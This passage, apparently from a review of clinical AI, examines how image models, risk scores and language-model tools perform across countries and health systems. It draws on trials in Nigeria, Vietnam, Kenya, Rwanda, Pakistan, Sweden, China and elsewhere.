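| Trained on HAM10000 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

The overall drop has several possible causes. Doctors had biopsied every lesion in the set, so the obviously harmless ones were missing and the rest were harder to tell apart. The HAM10000 training images came from a magnifying instrument held against the skin, whereas the Stanford images were ordinary photographs. Neither problem explains the gap between light and dark skin, because the researchers matched the two groups by type of diagnosis, age and sex. The gap closed when they trained the models further on some of the new photographs, which suggests that the original training data had too few images of dark skin. All the patients attended one American institution, so the result concerns skin tone and is little evidence of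 how the models would perform in another country.

In *Using artificial intelligence on dermatology conditions in Uganda*, Kamulegeya, Okello and colleagues (2023) tested a commercial app on 123 photographs of patients with dark skin. The app identified the right condition in 21 of them (17%), compared with the 69.9% its developers had reported for light skin. The Ugandan patients may also have had a different range of diseases, and their photographs may have differed in quality, so the drop cannot be attributed to skin tone alone.

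Newer test sets allow more careful checks. *PASSION for Dermatology* (Gottfrois, Gröger and colleagues, 2024) provides about 4,900 photographs of more than 1,600 patients in sub-Saharan Africa, most of them children. The photographs show common conditions such as eczema, scabies and fungal infections, so they can test an app like the one used in Uganda but not a model that looks for skin cancer.

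## Risk scores and language-model tools tested outside the countries where they were built

Many clinical AI systems use numbers or text rather than images. A risk score uses a few values from a patient's record, such as age, blood pressure and blood test results, to estimate the probability of an illness or death. A large language model takes text, such as a doctor's notes or a question, and writes a reply. A different scanner may not affect either tool, but both depend on what staff measure and write down, and on which tests and treatments a clinic can offer.

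### A maternal risk score in Nigeria

Public datasets of pregnancy records make it easy to build a model that identifies women at high risk of complications. *Asian AI models fail in Nigerian maternal care* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study from the *Journal of Future Artificial Intelligence and Technologies*. The researchers trained a model on Asian benchmark datasets and tested it on 382 records from three hospitals in south-western Nigeria. The model uses age, blood pressure, heart rate, blood glucose, body temperature and three measures of circulation derived from other readings.

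| Measure | Internal test | Nigerian hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC (95% confidence interval) | 0.964 (0.955 to 0.972) | 0.865 (0.822 to 0.905) |
| Sensitivity at 80% specificity | 95.7% | 74.5% |
| Expected calibration error | 0.045 | 0.234 |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted risk and observed rate across groups of patients with similar predictions. A value of 0.234 means the predictions were off by about 23 percentage points on average. If the model predicted a 40% risk for a group of women, the true rate could easily have been 17% or 63%. The model's ranking of women by risk held up much better than the predicted risks themselves.

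The model did worst in the third of women with the highest blood glucose, where its AUROC was 0.581 and it flagged two-thirds of the women who were not at high risk. Case mix may explain some of that drop, since women who all have high glucose will tend to have similar scores. The group is also small, probably about 127 women, and the AUROC's confidence interval runs from 0.430 to 0.732, so the model's true performance could be anywhere from no better than chance to fair. The false alarms are the clearer problem, because each one could send a healthy woman for extra care in hospitals that are short of staff.

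The choice of training data mattered about as much as the move to Nigeria. Models trained on a public dataset from the repositories Kaggle and UCI had an AUROC of 0.920 on the Nigerian records, while those trained on another from Mendeley had 0.816. The researchers also had to remove 1,987 duplicate records, more than the 1,524 benchmark records they then used. Developers who skip that step may test a model on copies of its own training data and overstate how accurate it would be in hospitals.

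The scoping review *Maternal Risk Prediction Models in Africa* found that most maternal risk models built in Africa were based on past health-facility records, and that researchers had validated few of them in other settings.

### A British Covid-19 model in Vietnam

In the Nigerian test, calibration suffered more than ranking, but a British model tested in Vietnam almost entirely lost its ability to rank patients. In *Generalizability assessment of AI models across hospitals*, Yang, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) started with a tool that uses vital signs and routine blood tests to identify patients with Covid-19 before laboratory results arrive. In an earlier study in Oxford, the tool had correctly ruled out the disease in 58.5% of the uninfected patients whom clinicians suspected of having it.

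The researchers trained new versions on Oxford data from before the pandemic and from its first wave, using only the inputs that Vietnamese hospitals also recorded. They set the threshold for 85% sensitivity, then tested the models at four British hospital groups and at infectious disease hospitals in Ho Chi Minh City and Hanoi. The Vietnamese figures below and all the sensitivities are for a neural network.

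| | Four British hospital groups | Ho Chi Minh City | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with Covid-19 | 4% to 12% | 74.7% | 65.4% |
| AUROC | 0.76 to 0.82 | 0.577 | 0.515 |
| Sensitivity | 69% to 84% | 91% | 83% |

The high sensitivity in Vietnam is misleading because the model flagged nearly everyone. Specificity was 14% in Ho Chi Minh City and 16% in Hanoi. At these rates, the model would flag about 90% of patients in Ho Chi Minh City, and a flag would raise the probability of Covid-19 only from 75% to 76%. The positive predictive value of 76% looks respectable on its own, but the tool provided almost no information.

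Missing inputs explain a small part of the failure. Restricting the model to the shared inputs lowered the AUROC at the British hospitals by roughly 0.05 to 0.10, but the model still ranked patients there reasonably well. Filling the gaps in the Vietnamese records with estimated values raised the AUROC in Ho Chi Minh City only to 0.590. The Vietnamese data also contained almost impossible values, such as a haemoglobin of 11 grams per litre, around a tenth of a normal level. Yang and colleagues kept these values because data in a working hospital would contain such errors too.

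Differences between the patients probably matter more. The two Vietnamese hospitals treat only infectious diseases and took the most severe Covid-19 cases, so many of their patients without Covid-19 would have had another serious infection, which can disturb blood counts and vital signs much as Covid-19 does. Most of the uninfected patients in the Oxford data were probably ordinary admissions, who are easier to distinguish from Covid-19 patients.

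Yang and colleagues also trained models from scratch in Vietnam, which helps to separate these explanations. If the British training data were the main problem, these local models should have done well, but those trained in Ho Chi Minh City and Hanoi had AUROCs of 0.664 and 0.662 at their own hospitals. Each lost little when tested at the other hospital. Adapting the British model with records from Ho Chi Minh City gave 0.707 in that city, though the confidence intervals overlapped. Local data therefore recovered some of the loss, but even the best of these models remained well below the British results. The task itself seems to have been harder at these hospitals, and performance might well have dropped similarly at a specialist infectious disease unit in London.

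### Intensive care models between and within countries

Intensive care units record vital signs and blood tests frequently, and several have released their records, so researchers can test one model on patients from several countries. An early example is *Predicting sepsis in multi-site, multi-national intensive care cohorts using deep learning* (2021), by Moor and colleagues. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment improves the chance of survival. The team compared a deep-learning system with simpler models and with the scores doctors already calculate at the bedside, both on patients from the databases used for training and on patients from other databases.

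*Artificial Intelligence in the Fight Against Antimicrobial Resistance* describes a study of 136,478 admissions in the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland. The system identified 80% of the patients who developed sepsis, a median of 3.7 hours before onset, with an AUROC of 0.846. That AUROC comes from internal validation, not from a test in another country. Sepsis is also hard to compare across countries because researchers usually date its onset partly from when doctors order cultures and antibiotics. A hospital that prescribes earlier will appear to have earlier sepsis, and a model could look worse there even if it recognises the illness equally well.

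*When Validation Fails* (Azam and Singh, 2025) cites a review of 572 prediction studies in intensive care, of which only 84 (14.7%) tested the model on data from hospitals in a different place.

Azam and Singh's own model failed when tested on other patients in the United States. They trained it on 7,167 intensive care stays in MIMIC-III, a database from a Boston hospital, to estimate a patient's average blood pressure from other measurements. They then tested it on 1,060 patients from eICU, which pools records from units across the country. Their main measure was R², the share of the variation between patients that a model explains. An R² of 0 means the model does no better than predicting the average for every patient, and a negative value means it does worse. For systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading), R² fell from 0.248 to −0.024, and the typical error rose from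 14.8 to 18.7 millimetres of mercury.

The eICU records lacked some of the inputs, so Azam and Singh built a second model from 16 measurements that both databases contain. Its R² fell from 0.214 to −0.115, which suggests that missing data was not the main cause. The model also relied on patterns in a hospital's routine, and how often staff took measurements differed more between the databases than any other input compared. Recalibration raised R² only to 0.024, but the researchers fitted the correction to the Boston data, so the result is little evidence of what a correction fitted to the new hospitals would achieve.

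The model explained only a quarter of the variation even in Boston, so it does not fairly represent better clinical models. But if Azam and Singh had tested it in Lagos instead, they might easily have blamed the result on the difference between the two countries.

### How place affects a language model's advice

General-purpose language models such as OpenAI's GPT-4o learn mostly from text produced in high-income health systems, as Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) point out in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The models may therefore be poorly suited to the diseases, record-keeping and resources of poorer countries.

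The most likely diagnosis depends on where the patient lives. A child with a fever in Norway probably has a viral infection, whereas in a malarial district a health worker should test for malaria first. A model that is not given the child's location may rank these diagnoses wrongly, even if it was trained on detailed information about both illnesses. Advice to prescribe an antibiotic that the clinic does not stock, or to order a scan in a town without a scanner, is useless. National guidelines can also recommend different first treatments for the same disease, partly because drug resistance varies.

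Language affects both the quality and the cost of a model's replies. Models process text in short fragments called tokens, and they split less common languages into more of them. In *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings*, Rutunda, Williams and colleagues (2026) found that replies in Kinyarwanda, Rwanda's national language, took 1,173 tokens on average, compared with 905 in English, although the number of words was similar. Each reply cost 0.44 US cents in Kinyarwanda and 0.35 in English, a trivial difference for a single reply. A model trained on little Kinyarwanda text may also perform less well in the language.

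A developer can correct for some of these differences without retraining the model, by adding local guidelines and drug lists to the instructions it receives with each case. This is an advantage over risk scores, which developers can't adjust without local patient data. But because the instructions affect accuracy, a hospital that uses the same model with different instructions can't assume it will perform as well as it did in testing.

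### Tests with written questions

The easiest way to check a model's regional knowledge is to ask it exam questions from the region. AfriMed-QA is a large set of English-language multiple-choice questions on African medicine, which Rutunda and colleagues call the first of its kind. Its developers found that models performed differently on African questions than on questions derived from American licensing exams. A multiple-choice exam in English can reveal gaps in knowledge, but it cannot show whether a model would give useful advice to a health worker who describes a patient in another language.

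Rutunda and colleagues came closer to that situation by asking 101 community health workers in four Rwandan districts to describe typical cases and record their questions aloud in Kinyarwanda. After nurses removed unclear or incomplete questions, 5,609 remained, about a fifth of them on malaria. Rwandan general practitioners and nurses wrote answers, as did five models: Gemini 2 Flash, GPT-4o, o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and Meditron-70B, a model adapted for medicine. Experts rated the answers to 506 questions on 11 qualities, each from 1 to 5.

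On questions in English, Gemini averaged 4.56 and GPT-4o 4.53, while Meditron scored lowest of the models at 3.99. Every model scored higher than the local clinicians, and Gemini beat the general practitioners by an average of 0.83 points. The raters seemed to prefer long, structured answers. Clinicians wrote briefly and fell furthest behind the models on leaving out important information, where general practitioners averaged 3.38. Some of those omissions may be real faults, but a busy clinician may also leave out what a trained health worker already knows. We cannot tell from the study how much of the gap would matter to a patient.

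In Kinyarwanda, Meditron's answers were unusable. The other four models scored 0.15 points lower on average than in English, but still above the clinicians. The raters judged different questions in each language, which could explain part of that small drop. The study also removed unclear questions, which made up more than a fifth of those the workers submitted, and linguists corrected the transcripts of the recordings before the models received them. In daily use, the models would receive the unclear questions and any speech recognition errors.

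*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* describes a similar comparison in Kenya. The paper presents the Kenyan and Rwandan results as evidence that leading models generalise well to front-line African care, provided developers adapt them to local languages and conditions. The results support that conclusion for written cases, but neither study tested the models' advice in patient care.

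All five models in the Rwandan test date from early 2025 or before, so the scores probably understate how well current models would answer the same questions. *Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a later plan to record real conversations between community health workers and patients in two other Rwandan districts and assess how a model could help. That study is observational, so it will not measure whether a model improves patients' outcomes.

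### AI Consult in Nairobi's clinics

The most detailed evidence from real patients comes from Kenya. Penda Health, a private network of clinics in Nairobi, relies on clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a supervised internship year and provide much of the country's primary care. Its tool, AI Consult, checks their work as they fill in the electronic record. When an officer finishes a field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the text so far, without the patient's name, to GPT-4o, which returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern, yellow is a notice that the officer may ignore, and red is a warning that the officer must read before continuing, though the officer still makes every decision.

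Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, explain how Penda fitted the tool to its clinics. The model's instructions summarise the relevant guidelines and give example cases for each colour. Early versions gave too many red warnings about incomplete patient histories. The missing questions were reasonable to ask, but meeting that standard would have changed Penda's way of working too much, so the team relaxed it while keeping red warnings for missing vital signs. In an audit of 100 cases from an earlier version, reviewers could mark advice as harmful if it suggested needless tests or locally unsuitable treatment. They found no such case.

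Korom and colleagues then compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Independent doctors read the notes and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. These reductions and the number of visits needed to avoid one error imply that the doctors found a diagnostic error in about a third of visits without the tool and a treatment error in over half. Most of these errors cannot have had serious short-term consequences, because only 4.3% of patients seen without the tool said at follow-up that they were not feeling better. Among patients seen with the tool, 3.8% said so, a difference that could be due to chance.

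The study has two other weaknesses. Reviewers judged care from the written notes, so a tool that makes notes more complete can lower the error count even if the treatment stays the same. The research team also came mainly from Penda and OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o. When a language model replaced the doctors as reviewer, the measured reduction in treatment errors grew from 13% to 22%. This is a reason for caution about any study in which one language model grades work that another has assisted.

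Agweyu and colleagues ran a trial in the same network between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which covered return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, and harms such as a missed diagnosis. A panel of Kenyan doctors judged each case without knowing which group it came from.

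Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), which favours the tool but is not statistically significant. Adjustment reversed the direction of the difference because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. At one clinic 1,088 patients saw officers with the tool and 401 saw officers without it, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. Comparing patients within clinics is fairer, but an estimate that changes direction with adjustment deserves less confidence than its size suggests. The researchers also planned the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, so it could easily miss a smaller effect.

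The notes improved when officers had the tool. A panel that reviewed 2,000 visits was more likely to find an appropriate diagnosis (odds ratio 1.74) and treatment plan (1.71). But the trial found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics. Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the custom of giving antibiotics for fever may be too ingrained, or that the group of patients was too small to show a change.

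In a separate review of 1,000 red warnings, experts rated 92% as safe and appropriate and 4% as unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The experts considered the officer's response unjustified in 72% of cases. GPT-4o's knowledge of Kenyan medicine was therefore probably not the main limit. A stronger model could remove some of the unsafe warnings, but it would not by itself make officers act on the good ones.

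Both studies used GPT-4o, and the trial used the version released in May 2025. Korom and colleagues write that better models (GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) arrived too late for their study, and that Penda valued fast replies over the deeper reasoning of the slower models. The software can work with any model, so Penda could replace GPT-4o without rebuilding the tool, but the trial's results would not necessarily apply to the new model. The results may also not apply to most Kenyan clinics, because Penda's clinics are urban, private and fully digital, and the network had raised its adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% before it introduced a language model.

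### Doctors in Pakistan

Trials in Pakistan have used written cases to test whether doctors reason better with a language model. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* reports one by a team at Lahore University of Management Sciences (LUMS). All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, according to LUMS. The researchers then gave half of them GPT-4o and the usual reference sources, and the rest only the usual sources. Experts scored the doctors' reasoning on up to six cases.

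An earlier American trial of similar design by Goh and colleagues, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, found no significant gain from access to a model. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the trial's scores.

| | Pakistan | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors who finished | 58 | 50 |
| Model | GPT-4o | GPT-4 |
| Score without the model | 42.6% (mean) | 74% (median) |
| Score with the model | 71.4% (mean) | 76% (median) |
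| Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) | 27.5 points (22.8 to 32.2) | 2 points (−4 to 8) |
| Score of the model alone | 11.5 points above doctors who used it | 92% (median) |

Several differences besides country could explain why language models helped the Pakistani doctors and not the American ones. The Pakistani doctors had a newer model and long training in how to question it, and their lower score without the model left far more room for improvement. The cases and graders may also have differed. Only a trial that gave doctors in both countries the same cases, model and training could separate these explanations.

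In both countries the model alone outscored the doctors who consulted it, so the doctors must have rejected or overlooked some correct advice. In 31% of cases in Pakistan, however, the doctors did better than the model. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi, who led the trial, said that these cases involved warning signs and contextual factors that the model seemed to have missed. One would expect such errors from a model with little local knowledge, but without a list of the contextual factors we cannot tell whether any were specific to Pakistan.

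Errors in a language model's advice are dangerous if doctors accept them. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a trial from mid-2025, 44 Pakistani doctors with the same length of training received GPT-4o's advice on six cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for doctors who received unaltered advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The average covers all six cases, so the loss on the three altered ones was probably about twice as large. Because the errors were planted, the trial does not show how often GPT-4o makes such errors in Pakistan.

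In a later trial with the same kind of participants, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 trained doctors advice from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, again with planted errors in three of six cases. Half of the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, a colour-coded reliability rating averaged from three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). Because every doctor had access to ChatGPT-5.1, the trial measured the effect of this added information and cannot show whether the newer model improves diagnosis in Pakistan more than GPT-4o did. The ratings would also work less well against errors of local knowledge, because models trained on similar text may share the same gaps and rate a wrong answer as reliable.

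## How the benefit measured in a trial depends on local care

A randomised trial measures the gain over existing care, so a system can be equally accurate in two countries but help patients much more in one of them. The Pakistani and American trials of language models gave tentative evidence of this.

### From accuracy to benefit

Suppose a clinic starts using a system that helps its staff to recognise a disease. The number of extra patients who are treated as a result is roughly:

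extra patients treated = patients seen × prevalence × (sensitivity with AI − sensitivity without AI) × share of the extra cases that reach treatment

The table applies this to two invented clinics, each with 1,000 patients and a disease that affects 5% of them. In both, staff who use the system find 85% of the cases.

| Per 1,000 patients | Clinic A | Clinic B |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients | 50 | 50 |
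| Found without AI | 30 (60%) | 40 (80%) |
| Found with AI | 42.5 (85%) | 42.5 (85%) |
| Extra cases found | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| Share who reach treatment | 40% | 95% |
| Extra patients treated | 5 | about 2.4 |

Clinic A finds five times as many extra cases as Clinic B because its staff miss more without help. But most of those patients never reach treatment, so its benefit is only about twice Clinic B's. If fewer than 19% of them reached treatment, Clinic A would benefit less than Clinic B. A study that measured only accuracy would give the same result in both clinics. This calculation also leaves out the harm from false alarms and assumes that treatment works equally well in both places.

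The 85% is the sensitivity of staff who use the system, which can differ a lot from the software's own sensitivity. If Clinic A's staff acted on only half of the correct flags for patients they would have missed, the system would add 6.25 cases instead of 12.5, and 2.5 treated patients instead of 5. In Nairobi, clinical officers fully followed the advice in only 20% of the red warnings that experts reviewed. Following every flag is also risky, because a system that is less accurate abroad gives more wrong advice. The Pakistani doctors who received planted errors did worse than those who received sound advice.

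Doctors' performance without AI can change too. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which doctors' rate of finding growths during colonoscopy without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4% after their hospitals began using AI routinely. The study compared two periods, so something else may have caused the fall. If the loss of skill is real, it matters most in hospitals that could lose access to the system because of a power cut or an unpaid licence.

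Few trials test whether clinical AI prevents deaths or further illness. Of the 31 cardiovascular trials that Ong and colleagues reviewed, 22 reported a significant benefit on their main outcome, but only three used death, a new vascular event or the return of the disease as that outcome. All three favoured AI. In Taiwan, alerts from software that reads electrocardiograms lowered deaths within 90 days among 15,965 patients (hazard ratio 0.83, 95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99). In China, a decision-support system for stroke lowered the rate of new vascular events within three months among 21,603 patients (hazard ratio 0.74, 0.58 to 0.93). The hospitals in both trials could presumably act on what the software reported, and the same alerts would not save lives in a hospital that could not.

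### Breast screening with two radiologists, one or none

In Sweden, two radiologists read each mammogram. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women there to this standard reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists read each mammogram and helped them spot suspicious areas. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups.

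Sensitivity here means the share of cancers found at screening, out of all those found at screening or before the next round. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it. Another 1.55 per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 in the standard group were found between rounds, a difference that could be due to chance. Screening with AI therefore found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared afterwards. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have surfaced within two years. Finding some of them early may have spared women harsher treatment, while others might never have caused harm. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer, so it is unknown even in Sweden whether screening with AI reduces them.

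A country where one radiologist reads each mammogram might gain more from AI support than Sweden did. *Breast cancer detection accuracy of AI in an entire screening population* analysed 257,671 mammograms from southern Denmark. The first radiologist alone had a sensitivity of 63.7%, and two radiologists together reached 73.9%, almost the same as the Swedish standard group. If AI support raised sensitivity to 80.5% everywhere, a programme with one reader would gain about 17 percentage points, compared with 7 in Sweden.

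This calculation is probably too optimistic. Two radiologists still read some of the mammograms in the Swedish AI group, and a programme that uses one reader per mammogram may not have a second one available. Direct evidence from South Korea, whose national programme uses one reader, also shows a smaller gain.

| Country | Usual readers | Cancers found per 1,000, usual reading | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
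| Sweden | Two | 5.0 | 6.4 |
| Germany | Two | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| South Korea | One | 5.01 | 5.70 |

The Korean figures come from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, and the German ones from *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. With AI, South Korea detected 0.7 more cancers per 1,000 women, half the gain in Sweden, even though only one reader checks each mammogram there. The comparison is rough, because breast cancer is not equally common in the three countries and the studies used AI in different ways. Only the Swedish study was randomised. In Germany, radiologists chose whether to use the software, so the women whose mammograms they read with it may have differed from the rest. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* pools the Swedish and Korean results with another Swedish-style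 comparison, in which AI replaced one of two readers, and gets a ratio of 1.13 (0.83 to 1.55). It advises against using that figure, because the studies addressed different questions.

The Swedish trial also cut the number of readings by 44%, which is valuable where radiologists are scarce. But the reduction came from dropping most second readings. A programme that already uses one reader per mammogram would save time only if it let the software clear some mammograms without a radiologist, which the Swedish trial did not test.

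In a country with no screening programme, doctors mostly find breast cancer after a woman notices a lump. Introducing AI-read mammograms there would mean setting up screening itself, with machines, radiographers, invitations, biopsies and surgery. The gain of 7 percentage points is of very little help in judging whether that would be worthwhile, because it comes from comparing two ways of reading mammograms that women were already having.

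### Colonoscopy in China, Europe and the United States

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one. AI software marks possible growths on the live video. *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy* cites a pooled analysis of 44 randomised trials, in which the software raised the detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%.

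*Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) lists the results of 48 randomised trials with 38,986 patients. The table below adds up the patients in each place, omitting places with only one or two trials and trials that spanned continents.

| Place | Trials | Patients | Detection rate without AI | With AI | Gain (percentage points) | Relative gain |
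|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainland China | 11 | 10,847 | 24.2% | 31.7% | 8 | 31% |
| Europe | 15 | 15,003 | 45.7% | 51.9% | 6 | 14% |
| Japan | 6 | 2,884 | 51.4% | 57.3% | 6 | 11% |
| United States | 6 | 4,726 | 42.2% | 45.6% | 3 | 8% |

In relative terms, AI seems to increase adenoma detection about four times as much in China as in the United States. Much of that difference is because the detection rate without AI was lower in China. In absolute terms, doctors using AI found adenomas in 6 to 8 more patients per 100 in China, Europe and Japan, and in 3 more in the United States.

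China's low starting rate could reflect differences in patients rather than doctors missing more, because the detection rate depends on both how many patients have adenomas and how many of those patients the doctor identifies. If 30% of patients at one hospital and 60% at another have an adenoma, and doctors at both miss one such patient in five, the detection rates will be 24% and 48%. The second hospital has more to gain from AI because it misses 12 patients per 100 instead of 6. Shinozaki and colleagues use typical rates of 25% for people at average risk and 50% for people with a positive stool test, so a difference in who is referred could produce the whole gap between China and Europe.

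Trials that examine each patient twice in a row can measure missed adenomas directly. In the pooled analysis of 44 trials, doctors in these trials missed 35.3% of adenomas without AI and 16.1% with it. These figures do not show whether the miss rate differs between countries.

Results also varied more within each place than between places. With AI, the change in detection rate ranged from −11 to +8 points in the American trials, from 0 to +15 in the Chinese trials, and from −4 to +15 in the European trials. The choice of product does not explain this variation. Medtronic's GI Genius raised the detection rate by 14 points in one Italian trial, 8 in an American one, 4 in a French one and 2 in a Spanish one.

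Doctors' skill is another possible explanation. *A computer-aided detection system in the everyday setting* reports a trial at seven hospitals in Europe and Canada, where experienced doctors found adenomas in 38.4% of patients with AI and 37.7% without it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five trials with less experienced doctors and found rates of 46.2% with AI and 38.2% without it, or one more patient with an adenoma found for every 15 colonoscopies. These results fit the idea that AI helps most where unaided performance is weakest. But when Shinozaki and colleagues kept only the trials with experienced doctors, the benefit was largely the same as in the full set, so experience alone cannot explain why the benefit varies.

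*Asia-Pacific consensus on the use of artificial intelligence in colorectal cancer screening* concludes from 21 trials, 12 of them from the region, that the benefit holds across different practices. That is a fair reading of the average direction of the effect, but it predicts the benefit at a particular hospital much less well, because the individual trials found relative gains from 12% to 70%. A trial that followed one protocol in several countries would give a cleaner comparison. *Late‐breaking trials in IBD*, a set of conference abstracts, includes one such trial, Project CAD, with investigators in Japan, Taiwan and South Korea.

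Differences in follow-up matter less for AI in colonoscopy than for most other uses of AI, because the doctor can usually remove an adenoma during the same procedure. Doctors also see the software's marks while they work, so they are unlikely to overlook them. Patients still need to reach a hospital that offers colonoscopy. The main trials also measured adenomas, not cancers or deaths.

### Heart disease in pregnancy in Nigeria

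Peripartum cardiomyopathy is a weakening of the heart late in pregnancy or in the months after birth. Its symptoms, such as breathlessness and swollen legs, resemble those of normal pregnancy, so doctors often diagnose it late. Nigeria has the highest reported rate in the world, about one in 100 births.

*Artificial intelligence guided screening for cardiomyopathies in an obstetric population* (Adedinsewo, Morales-Lara and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial of AI screening at six Nigerian hospitals. Of the 1,195 women in the main analysis, 587 had a heart ultrasound at the start of the study and two AI readings, one from a standard ECG and one from a digital stethoscope that records heart sounds and a short ECG. The other 608 received usual care, with an ultrasound only if their doctor ordered one.

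The stethoscope and ultrasound together identified a weakly pumping heart in 24 women (4.1%), compared with 12 (2.0%) in usual care. The odds ratio was 2.12 (1.05 to 4.27), and staff had to screen 47 women to find one extra case. The ECG software identified 20 cases (3.4%), which was not significantly more than usual care. To exclude cases that only the ultrasound revealed, the researchers counted a case in the screening group only if the software had also flagged it.

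This precaution makes the comparison of diagnoses fairer, but the two groups also differed in their access to ultrasound. Every woman the AI flagged had an ultrasound as part of the study. In the usual-care group, a doctor had to suspect a problem and order the scan, and the woman might have had to pay for it. The doubling is therefore the effect of AI plus a guaranteed ultrasound. A clinic that bought the stethoscope but left women to pay for the scan would probably find fewer cases.

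At the first visit, the stethoscope flagged 122 of the 580 women with usable recordings, and 22 of those flagged had a weak heart. At that rate, screening 1,000 women would require about 210 ultrasounds to confirm 38 cases. All six hospitals were teaching hospitals with at least two cardiologists each, while the country had about 450 cardiologists for 213 million people in 2023, or one for every 470,000.

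Adedinsewo, Onietan and colleagues (2025), in *Contextual challenges in implementing artificial intelligence for healthcare in low-resource environments*, describe obstacles to treating flagged patients even at these hospitals. Power cuts often forced staff to postpone ultrasounds. Many women lived far away, and most patients in Nigeria pay for care themselves. Some women who felt well did not believe the diagnosis or expected a miraculous cure, so they saw no need for medicine. In the north, where 31 of the 36 cases in the trial occurred, husbands often decided whether women sought care. The stethoscope runs on a battery, which suits places with unreliable electricity, but its app was not available in Nigerian app stores when the study began, so the team loaded it onto tablets bought in the United States.

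The trial left treatment to the women's own doctors and did not show that screening improved their health. Twelve women died in the screening group and three in usual care (hazard ratio 4.20, 1.18 to 14.87). Adedinsewo and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how they learned of deaths, because Nigeria has no national death registry and the team had closer contact with the screened women. In one case, relatives told the researchers by phone for months that a woman was well, until her husband revealed that she had died. A heart test would also be unlikely to cause the seven deaths in the screening group that were from non-cardiac or unknown causes, a category with no deaths in usual care. Missed deaths in the usual-care group or chance are therefore more likely explanations, though the trial cannot confirm either.

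#### The same idea in other countries

Ong and colleagues compared the Nigerian trial with three others that used AI to find heart failure or a weakly pumping heart.

| Country | AI tool | Patients | Effect on new diagnoses (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | Stethoscope | 1,195 | Odds ratio 2.12 (1.05 to 4.27) |
| Taiwan | ECG | 13,631 | Hazard ratio 1.50 (1.11 to 2.03) |
| United States | ECG | 22,641 | Odds ratio 1.32 (1.08 to 1.61) |
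| United Kingdom | Stethoscope | 1,553,175 | Rate ratio 0.94 (0.86 to 1.02) |

The estimate is largest in Nigeria, which has the fewest specialists, as one would expect if AI helps most where usual care detects the fewest cases. But the Nigerian interval is wide enough to include the Taiwanese and American results, and a statistical test did not detect a difference among the three. The women in Nigeria were also pregnant or had recently given birth, unlike most of the patients in Taiwan and the United States.

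Accuracy is unlikely to explain why the British result differs clearly from the rest. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) gave the stethoscope to 96 general practices with 701,933 registered patients and compared them with 109 practices without it. Over a year, clinicians recorded 12,725 examinations with the device, enough to cover fewer than 2% of the patients. Even a large gain among the patients examined would have added little to total diagnoses.

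*AI-enabled stethoscopes show promise for improving diagnosis of cardiovascular conditions* (Medcalf) reports that use declined in some practices because the device added steps to each visit and did not connect well with the electronic records. Doctors diagnosed heart failure nearly twice as often in patients they examined with the device as in those they did not. But doctors chose whom to examine with it and may have picked patients who already seemed ill, so this does not prove that the device caused the difference. In Nigeria, research staff screened every woman in the AI group. A Nigerian health service that handed out stethoscopes without such staff might get a result closer to the British one.

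Accuracy seems less uncertain than benefit. *Validating ECG-Based Artificial Intelligence Models for Cardiomyopathy Detection in Obstetric Patients* tested two ECG models on 1,820 women in the United States, Nigeria, Israel and Pakistan. The newer model ranked women well by likelihood of cardiomyopathy in every region, but its sensitivity varied between sites, which is a reason to check its threshold locally.

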